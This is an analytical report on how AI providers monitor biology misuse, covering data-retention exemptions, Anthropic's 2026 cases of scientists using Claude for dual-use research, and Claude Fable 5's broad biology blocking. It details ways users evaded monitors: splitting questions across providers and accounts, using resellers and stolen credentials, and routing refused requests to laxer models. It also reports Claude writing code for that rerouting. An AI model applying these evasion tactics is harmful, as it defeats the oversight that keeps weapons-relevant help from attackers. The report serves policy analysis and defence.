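Companies can monitor their own chat products most fully, because consumers can't get the exemptions that businesses can. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither requests nor answers, never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when a Claude user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. But if a classifier flags the conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

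Business terms vary with the model and the seller. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Covered Models*, OpenAI's developer documentation, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and Microsoft's privacy documentation. The terms date from November 2026, except Microsoft's, which date from May. AWS is Amazon's cloud business. Amazon sells models through Bedrock, and Microsoft sells them through Foundry. Claude Fable is a version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with extra safeguards, especially for cyber and biology.

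| Route | Automated checks | What the seller stores | Who may read it | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable from Anthropic | Real-time classifiers | Everything, for at least 30 days | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
| OpenAI's API | Checks on each exchange | Logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Zero retention or modified monitoring, if OpenAI approves |
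| Claude Fable on Bedrock | Real-time classifiers | Everything, for up to 30 days | AWS | Zero retention until 31 December 2026 for eligible customers |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Classifiers | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated analysis | Zero retention on request, for eligible customers |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Classifiers | Some flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Google | Automatic for customers with a master agreement |
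| Claude Fable and recent GPT models on Google Cloud | Classifiers | Everything, for up to 30 days | Google, after a flag | Zero retention for some models, if the developer approves |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Real-time filters | Samples, after signs of abuse | Microsoft | Approved customers can turn off storage and human review |

Automated checks run on every route, but the documentation rarely specifies which checks look for biological weapons. A general filter for harmful content differs from Anthropic's weapons classifiers and OpenAI's two-stage monitor. The documents also don't give the share of traffic exempt from storage, so outsiders can't calculate how much traffic a provider could examine later.

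Google stores less of its cloud customers' traffic to its own Gemini models than to its competitors' strongest models. It logs everything sent to Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra unless the customer has an exemption. For most Gemini models, it may log a prompt if a classifier flags it as suspicious, and it exempts customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of accepting the standard online terms. Only one Gemini model has stricter rules, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cyber restrictions, and even there customers with a master agreement keep the logs in their own environment, where Google's staff can't read them. Customers with master agreements probably include many universities and drug companies, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology, and someone misusing a model there would be hard to notice.

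Use of older models often leaves no record either. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose traffic Bedrock does not retain, whatever setting the customer chooses. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models, except those under the stricter rules.

The cloud arrangements also split the evidence between companies. AWS does not share retained content with Anthropic or OpenAI, and Microsoft does not make prompts to OpenAI's models on Foundry available to OpenAI. Claude on Foundry is an exception, because Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. Someone who spreads questions over Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API could therefore leave each company with only part of the record.

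### What zero retention removes

Under zero retention, a provider can still run a classifier while the request and answer are in its computers' memory, block a dangerous answer, and then discard the text. It can also record that an account triggered an alarm, but it cannot go back and reread the exchange. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction individually, although harmful intentions often become clear only when several are read together.

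A simple calculation shows how much difference the history can make. Suppose that one user in a million is working on a weapon, and that each question this person sends is three times as likely to come from a weapon-builder as from an ordinary user. If the questions are independent evidence, then after *n* of them

odds of a weapon-builder = (1/1,000,000) × 3*ⁿ*.

One question raises the odds to three in a million, which is far too low to act on. Twelve questions raise them to about 0.53, a probability of roughly one in three, and a reviewer should look at that account. If a monitor keeps no record of earlier questions, its estimate never rises above three in a million. If the user splits the twelve questions evenly among three companies that don't share data, each company sees only four, which raise the odds to 81 in a million.

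Real evidence accumulates more slowly than this, because a virologist with one legitimate project also asks many related questions. But a provider that doesn't keep earlier questions still loses a lot of evidence. It could preserve some of it by keeping a running score for each account and deleting the text. It could not then check whether the score was a false alarm, or notice that two harmless-looking questions make sense only as steps in the same plan.

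Stored text also lets a provider correct its own mistakes. When Anthropic discovered that the classifiers had been off for its contractors' conversations, it could search those conversations only because it had kept them. If the same fault had affected a customer with zero retention, Anthropic would have had nothing to search. Without stored text, a provider also can't run a better classifier over last month's traffic to find a jailbreak that the old one missed.

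Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI does not offer it for file storage, fine-tuning or batch processing, because those features need to store data to work. When a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review even if the customer has zero retention, because US law requires the company to report such material.

### Retention as a condition for the strongest models

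On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on its own platform and on every cloud that offered them. Customers could keep zero retention for older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as a long espionage campaign or repeated attempts to find a jailbreak.

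Businesses objected quickly. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites reports by Reuters and The Verge. On Bedrock, the terms changed who received customers' data as well as how long it was stored. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that data from every earlier model had stayed inside AWS, but Fable 5 required customers to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, where people might read them.

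By November, AWS had dropped that requirement. It now keeps the data and does any human review itself. This probably reassures customers who already trust AWS with their files, but it means the people reading flagged conversations don't work for the company that built the classifiers. Google Cloud's documentation still includes a requirement to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's own page, the data stays in Google's cloud. Customers therefore can't tell from these documents who can read their prompts.

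Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was testing a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer stores the content on its own infrastructure or, in a version OpenAI was still developing, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. If automated systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert and decides whether to act. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content in an appeal.

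OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer after giving written notice. One replacement keeps the content in encrypted logs that staff do not read unless the law requires it. Another, used when OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, lets staff read whatever the classifiers flag.

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons, and sends flags directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, in industries including finance, healthcare and law.

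Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not sufficient, and monitoring for these customers works roughly that way. Some companies that build products on Claude can also offer zero retention to their own business customers, which puts another company between Anthropic and the eventual user.

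Sending flags to the customer works well if the culprit is one employee of an honest company, but not if the customer is a front for the people seeking the weapon. Limiting the programme to established companies makes a front unlikely. However, Anthropic reports that some misuse involves stolen enterprise credentials. Someone using a bank's stolen credentials would also get the bank's exemption, and probably wouldn't be stopped until the bank's staff read the alert.

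### The privacy case and the replies to it

Much of the exempt work is confidential for good reasons. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold privileged documents, unpublished financial results and safety reports that only certain people may lawfully see. Letting strangers read this material can do harm even if nothing leaks. Stored copies can also attract thieves, and a court may order the provider to keep them longer than planned.

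False alarms extend the intrusion beyond the real suspects. In the earlier hypothetical case, a 0.1% false positive rate meant wrongly flagging about one biology exchange in ten. If every flagged exchange were stored for two years, the burden would fall mostly on biologists, and some might stop asking about pathogens altogether. This chilling effect is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record.

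Supporters of monitoring reply that it can be narrow. The exception for child abuse images shows that a provider can keep content in one severe category and discard the rest. But weapons biology is harder to separate, because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

Short retention also limits the damage from a leak, but it makes some misuse harder to detect. Someone who asks two revealing questions a week for six months asks about 52. If records are kept for 30 days, only eight or nine of those questions are available at a time. With eight, the calculation above gives a probability of about one in 150, compared with one in three for twelve. Keeping suspicious accounts' records longer would help, if the early questions are suspicious enough to trigger the longer retention.

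Automated review without human reading is the best of the replies, because it keeps the history while exposing little of it. But if OpenAI sees only a category and a severity in an alert, it may have to restrict a scientist without knowing what the scientist asked, and the scientist may have to reveal confidential work to appeal. Customers also have to trust that the software sends out only what the provider promises. An independent audit of that software would address more of the privacy objection than another promise about staff access.

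### What other developers disclose

Other developers' accounts from 2025 are shorter. xAI's model card for Grok 4 described input filters for biological and chemical weapons. DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* on its R1 model described how the company's own service uses a keyword list to pick out risky conversations, which a language model then reviews. Meta published Llama Guard, a classifier that developers can run alongside its open-weight Llama models, and Mistral offered developers the moderation classifier it used in its own chatbot.

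These disclosures cover different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. A filter on DeepSeek's own website, for example, has no effect on someone who downloads R1, and Llama Guard has no effect if the person running Llama leaves it out. Alibaba and Moonshot, two other large Chinese developers, also released major models as open weights, so the monitoring on their own services covers only a small part of those models' use.

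### Do open-weight models make monitoring pointless?

The developer of an open-weight model receives no requests from people who run their own copies, so it can't block, store or report them. Those users can also train away the model's refusals. A cloud company that hosts the model could monitor its use, but often keeps less data than it does for closed models. AWS, for instance, excludes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention rule that covers OpenAI's other models on Bedrock.

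Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and covers general ability. The gap in biology could be wider if developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, or narrower if someone trains an open model further on biology.

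If open models trail closed ones by about three months, critics have a strong argument. An attacker who expects a project to take half a year loses little by waiting for an open model, which they can use without being monitored. The argument is strongest for known weapons. Once an open model gives a novice all the help that matters, blocking the same help in a better closed model stops only people who don't know about the open model or can't run it.

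There may still be many such people, because many would-be attackers are careless and the most familiar chatbots are closed. Running the largest open models also takes expensive hardware or a hosting company, which is a third party that could keep records. The three-month delay continues to help for as long as the gap lasts, because attackers who avoid monitoring have to use weaker models than defenders can. This matters most for novel weapons, where even an expert team may need the best model available.

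Three months is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines, but it is long enough to warn laboratories, tighten the screening of DNA orders or reconsider the release of an open model. Monitoring closed models is therefore worth paying for as long as they are clearly ahead of open models in dangerous biology. Judging how much it is worth requires regular comparisons of their abilities in that field, because the gap there can't be inferred from the gap in general ability.

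## Scientists using Claude for dual-use research

People have already exploited several of these gaps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could lead to medicines or to weapons. The scientists in all five cases had got around the rules that bar the use of Claude in certain countries, and one group accessed Claude through a service with zero data retention. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

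None of the cases is a known weapons plot. Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company doesn't know whether the scientists in the chikungunya case meant their research for weapons (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times).

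The word "blocked" in that headline overstates what the monitoring did. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the original requests in only one of the five cases. In the other four, Claude did much of what the scientists asked, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

| Research | Main reason for concern | What the classifiers blocked | Model | Claude's help | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
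| Chikungunya virus | A plan to strengthen the virus at a military institute | The original grant requests | Not stated | Later edited research papers and wrote software for the platform | Operator back within days |
| Avian influenza | Possible pandemic strain, hidden identity | Nothing reported | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Limited and mainly clerical, in Anthropic's view | No return reported |
| Orthopoxviruses | Live viruses at a state-associated laboratory | Nothing | Opus 5 | A complete grant application; no estimate of uplift | No return reported |
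| Venom toxins | Paralysing toxins in a state-supported programme | Little | Not stated | An atlas and design software; no estimate of uplift | No return reported |
| Redesigned toxins | Deliberately vague progress reports | Little | Not stated | Design work and reports; no estimate of uplift | No return reported |

### A ban that lasted days

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. This combination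 led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

The investigators found that the business behind the request ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many of these scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers knew these customers disliked being blocked, so they built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

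The platform's traffic was covered by a zero-retention arrangement, which hid its content from Anthropic. Anthropic probably learned as much as it did because the developers also used Claude for their own work, through accounts the arrangement didn't cover.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and warned government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again, using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

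The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and checked before launch that these requests would not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. A classifier trained to recognise weapons biology would probably not have flagged most of this work, because it was ordinary programming.

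Anthropic infers that the chikungunya research also went beyond a funding proposal, because Claude later helped edit papers from the project. The papers described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms than the proposal had. The milder wording may have been meant to disguise the work, or it may have accurately described what the experiments found.

The ban therefore delayed the operator by a few days, although the investigation also let Anthropic warn others. The classifier's effect is harder to judge because, as Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic did not name the model that received the refused requests or say whether it answered them. If that model did answer them, the classifier only changed which company's model provided the help.

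Bans also failed to last in other cases in the report. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using Claude's answers on a huge scale to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the fraudulent accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that several organisations were buying access from the same resellers.

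Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together, instead of banning them one by one. It can also demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a barred country. These measures should make replacement accounts more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop the resellers altogether, because the resellers already use false identities and access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

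### Bird flu research on the weakest models

Also in May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher using Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic avian influenza viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe disease outside the respiratory tract. These viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people. Knowing what would let them do so could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. The experiments could also lead to an accident.

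The researcher appeared to work at a credible institution but hid their identity by using an anonymous email address and connecting through the United States. Over several weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about the scientific literature, study design, data analysis and writing. The plan was at an early stage, but the data suggested that the research group probably had the viruses in its laboratory.

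Every exchange took place on Claude Sonnet 4 or, after Anthropic retired that model, on Haiku 4.5. Neither model had the weapons classifiers as of February 2026. Anthropic considers this a success because the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones, which could give only limited help.

That is plausible, since few scientists would otherwise choose an old model for demanding work. But Anthropic does not report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was refused, and cost or habit could also explain the choice. Anthropic has clearer evidence from cybersecurity. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

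Anthropic's estimate that the help was "primarily clerical" is also somewhat doubtful. The help it describes includes developing ideas for the study and designing it, which most scientists would not call clerical. Someone who sends thousands of messages presumably finds the answers useful. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 had also come close to the company's threshold for concern on one long virology task.

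Even if Anthropic is right about these two models, the protection may not last. When Anthropic retires a weak model, the weakest one left is usually more capable. Unless Anthropic extends the classifiers to its cheaper models as they improve, a researcher who keeps using models without them will get more help each year.

### A grant application in an hour

In the orthopoxvirus case, the account belonged to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. The work would take place at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities and live viruses.

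The draft took about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and fallback strategies. The classifiers did not intervene, because the application's stated aim was to understand how to weaken such a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

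Anthropic does not estimate the uplift in this case or say whether an expert judged the draft, how much of it the customer corrected, or whether anyone funded the project. A scientist at such a laboratory could probably have written an application without Claude, so the clearest gain is the time saved. This matters because a research group can pursue more ideas if each proposal takes an hour instead of several weeks.

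The speed also leaves less time for monitoring. The bird flu researcher sent thousands of messages over weeks, which gave Anthropic many chances to notice, while the grant applicant needed only one session. A reviewer who opens a flag the next morning can ban the account, but the customer already has the document. When a model can complete the work in an hour, only real-time blocking can stop it from helping, and the classifiers had no rule against the grant applicant's request.

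### Toxins outside the classifiers' purpose

The two toxin cases involved compounds that cannot spread from person to person. In one, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins from many animals, and then to build software that generates improved versions of them. The stated purpose was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, which is a respectable aim. Gounder mentions that the GLP-1 drugs came from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. But the atlas also covered paralysing toxins related to export-controlled substances, and international assessments had raised concerns about the same class of toxins in the researcher's location.

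Anthropic adds that the researcher cited articles about the dual-use nature of protein design, and treats this as a sign that the researcher understood the danger. It is such a sign, but a conscientious scientist would cite the same articles.

In the other case, a researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme, again mostly with therapeutic aims. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to be vague about what some of the material was. This looks more suspicious than citing an article, although scientists may be vague about unpublished work because they fear competitors.

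The classifier let most of this through, as Anthropic had intended, because the users were skilled researchers working on new molecules, not novices seeking known weapons. Anthropic banned both accounts in May for breaking its regional rules. A researcher doing the same work in a permitted country might well have kept the account.

### Why single exchanges are not enough

A classifier that scores one exchange cannot identify the project the user is working on, but weeks of the account's history often reveal it. An investigator who links several accounts may also discover who runs them and which institution that person works for.

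Research divides into small tasks, such as reading papers, cleaning data, choosing a statistical test and editing a report. Most of these are harmless by themselves and look the same in a dangerous project as in thousands of ordinary ones. A classifier has to allow them, so a user can complete much of a dangerous project with permitted answers, even without trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose that 100,000 people use a model for biology in a month, that a certain project requires five kinds of help, and that 5% of users ask for each kind. A monitor that flagged any one kind would flag 5,000 people. If the five kinds were unrelated, the expected number of users who asked for all of them by chance would be

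100,000 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.03.

The combination would then identify the project almost perfectly, although no single request would.

Real requests are related, because anyone who studies the same virus needs roughly the same help. If 200 of the users are vaccine researchers working on that virus, reading whole accounts would narrow 5,000 suspects to a little over 200. Narrowing them further requires information from outside the conversations, such as who funds the work and where it takes place. The military institute served this purpose in the chikungunya case.

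Anthropic encountered the same problem outside biology. A company ran more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, with Claude writing their messages, and deceived at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that runs these investigations, lists automated detection, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as starting points. Anthropic says that a classifier's block led to the chikungunya investigation, but it doesn't say what led to the other four. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its routine monitoring would find similar cases again or whether finding these took some luck.

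Resellers make even an account's history unreliable. The account in the orthopoxvirus case contained work from more than a dozen customers, so a reviewer would have had to separate their projects before judging any of them. A reseller can also spread one customer's questions over many accounts. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. If a network of that size assigned questions to accounts at random, five questions from one scientist would go to five different accounts 99.7% of the time. Investigators would have to connect those accounts through other evidence, as Anthropic did when it traced the orthopoxvirus reseller's logins to a group of accounts it had already banned.

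A reseller's secrecy is also weak evidence about its customers. Some people don't know they are using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. A scientist who buys access from a reseller may know more than Moonshot's customers did, but the reseller usually chooses how to hide the traffic.

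### The 30-day review

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

Some news reports made this sound worse than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anthropic contributed to the misreading by introducing the review with a remark about the range of potentially concerning activity on its platform. If most of the 35 were ordinary science, at most about 17 had notable dual-use potential, and the true number could be much lower.

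Anthropic does not say how its review linked activity to an institution, which countries or models it included, who judged the projects, or how many were dual-use. The review could not have examined the text of conversations that Anthropic had not stored, and it would have missed scientists who hid their affiliations well. A 30-day window would capture only part of a longer project.

The result is still useful as a minimum. Scientists at institutions that Anthropic tries to exclude used Claude for about 35 projects in a single month, so the company's regional controls regularly failed to keep these users out. But the review can't show how common dangerous research is at those institutions or among Claude's users in general.

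### Acting without proof of intent

Anthropic banned these scientists without knowing what they intended. According to Volz, it did so mainly because missing a weapons project could have severe consequences.

Anthropic also argues that waiting for users to state their intention openly would catch mostly careless people. A sophisticated weapons programme can present its work as medicine or defence, and its scientists may believe this themselves. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

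The Soviet example is a good reason not to rely on what a scientist says. But the same reasoning makes it very hard for innocent scientists to clear themselves, because even a sincere and detailed explanation would prove nothing about the programme behind their work.

The argument from severe consequences can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an account serves a weapons project, *H* the harm from such a project, *e* the share of that harm a ban would prevent, and *C* the cost of wrongly banning a scientist. A ban is worthwhile if

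*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *H* is 10,000 times *C* and a ban is completely effective, Anthropic should act once *p* exceeds about 0.01%. At that threshold, 10,000 bans might stop one weapons project and cut off 9,999 legitimate scientists. If the user soon returns and the ban prevents only 1% of the harm, the threshold rises to about 1%. A mistaken ban also does less damage if a legitimate scientist can return just as easily, but honest scientists are less likely to open a new account under a false name, so a weakly enforced ban can fall most heavily on the people who obey it.

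All the users had broken Anthropic's regional rules, so it could avoid part of this problem by banning them for that, without having to prove they were working on weapons. But the rules also exclude a vaccine researcher in a barred country, and they don't help with a similar case in a country Anthropic serves.

In the longer term, Anthropic wants to offer help with the most advanced biology only to trusted users it has vetted. It argues that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm when it can't identify the user's intent. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, likewise told Volz that only trusted researchers should have access to such models.

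Vetted access would work well against impostors, because vetting can confirm that a person works at a real laboratory. But a state programme could employ qualified scientists in real laboratories with respectable grants, and several of the scientists in these cases already seemed to have such credentials and funding. The provider would still have to decide which institutions and governments to trust.

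### What outsiders can and cannot check

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. All the pathogens occur naturally, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute may also be trying to protect soldiers, as the United States military does when it funds infectious disease research.

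Koblentz accepts that hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of a secret programme, but it could also mean that a scientist wants the best available tool. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the help that colleagues in America and Europe already have.

To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would examine the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence about the country's activities. Anthropic may have some of this information, but outsiders can't check it because the company withheld the names and countries. It had a good reason to withhold them, since the scientists may have done nothing wrong, but readers must take its word for what the scientists asked and how much Claude helped.

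This makes it easy to read more into the cases than Anthropic claims. Weber called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic gave evidence of state support in some cases, but no evidence that the scientists were developing weapons.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, by its biosecurity specialist David Stiefel, praises Anthropic's openness and sensibly warns against both dismissing the findings and overreacting to them. Stiefel is also encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity, but in the chikungunya case the disruption lasted only days.

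Legitimate scientists have also complained about Anthropic's restrictions. Sørensen (2026) writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that the company's recent limits on biology have frustrated many people doing entirely legitimate research, including hobbyists. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay published before the report, argued that imagined catastrophes do not justify such limits and that Chinese models would make them pointless in under a year. The September cases partly answer the objection about imagined catastrophes because they are real, although none includes a proven attempt to build a weapon. They also support the point about other models, since the chikungunya platform had another model ready for the requests Claude refused.

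Anthropic has faced similar doubts about its evidence before. After it reported a cyber-espionage campaign in 2025, *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* noted that the lack of detail made its claims difficult to evaluate. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic with catching and publishing the biology cases, but wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Gounder that these efforts were voluntary.

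An independent assessor could check the evidence without exposing the scientists. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* proposes a similar check on another Anthropic document, the company's assessment of the chemical and biological risk from a new model. A third party would see all the non-public data, ask further questions and publish its conclusions. For the September cases, an assessor could establish whether the bird flu researcher had tried the stronger models and how many of the 35 projects were dual-use. With the competitor's records as well, the assessor could also establish whether the competitor's model had answered the requests that Claude refused.

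## Claude Fable 5: blocking most of biology

The toxin researchers in Anthropic's September report got most of the help they wanted because the classifiers were built to stop novices seeking known weapons. By then, Anthropic had decided that this focus was too narrow for its strongest model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology requests, including harmless ones, and sent them to a weaker model.

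Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 runs without some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners, at first mainly organisations that defend important software.

### What had changed in the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, shows little change on the tests for known weapons. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the human experts' average, but its restricted predecessor, Mythos Preview, had scored 57%. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 on the first task, and Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded. As with many earlier models, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons.

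The new evidence came from research tasks. In one exercise, six pairs each planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each pair consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that plans like these would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

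Anthropic calls this its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. But no pair worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. And with only six pairs, the specialists could easily have lost by chance even if they still had a moderate advantage.

Two tests used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. In the first, models had to predict how well genetic sequences would perform and then design better ones. Mythos 5's predictions beat the 90th percentile of 57 people who took the same test, most of them candidates for skilled jobs in the field. One of its eight design attempts beat the best human's. In the second test, models had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would still assemble.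 Some earlier models did worse when given a misleading set of training data, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

Mythos 5 also had considerable weaknesses. In a trial where five teams planned a catastrophic attack with its help, every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced a truly new idea, chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory.

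Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could do this in a few areas at most. It also thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. A model can therefore make a dangerous team more likely to succeed and still be below the threshold, if the team already has its specialists. Anthropic added the new safeguards anyway, which was sensible given how close the judgement was.

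### Why recipes are the wrong thing to look for

A novice who wants to make a known weapon has to ask for instructions at some point, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. An expert team already knows the standard methods. It wants help comparing designs, analysing data or finding out why an experiment failed, and vaccine researchers want the same help.

At the launch, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. For example, the skill measured by the virus-shell test helps people develop gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. It may not be possible to tell from the text of a request which purpose the user has in mind.

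The cases in Anthropic's September report fit this account. According to Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026), Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that people rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon and instead ask for specialised help one piece at a time.

If a classifier can't distinguish a dangerous expert from an honest one, the provider can either help both or refuse both. Anthropic chose to refuse both until it could check who was asking. This also simplified the classifier's task, because biology is easier to recognise than bad intentions. At Fable's launch, being about biology was nearly enough by itself to get a request blocked, whereas OpenAI's monitor uses the topic only to decide what to examine further.

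### Rerouting instead of refusing

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes automatically to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August), and the user sees which model answered. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting, including rerouting triggered by the classifiers for cyber misuse and for attempts to copy the model.

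Rerouting inconveniences an ordinary user much less than a refusal does, because someone who asks about a blood test still gets an answer from a very good model. This probably made such broad blocking commercially tolerable.

Rerouting requests to Opus 5 also limits the protection. Opus 5 has classifiers against known weapons, but it will help with a good deal of dual-use research, as the orthopoxvirus case showed. A rerouted user therefore loses only the capability that Fable has beyond Opus. The notice that another model has answered is fair to scientists, but attackers can use it to learn exactly which wording set off the classifier.

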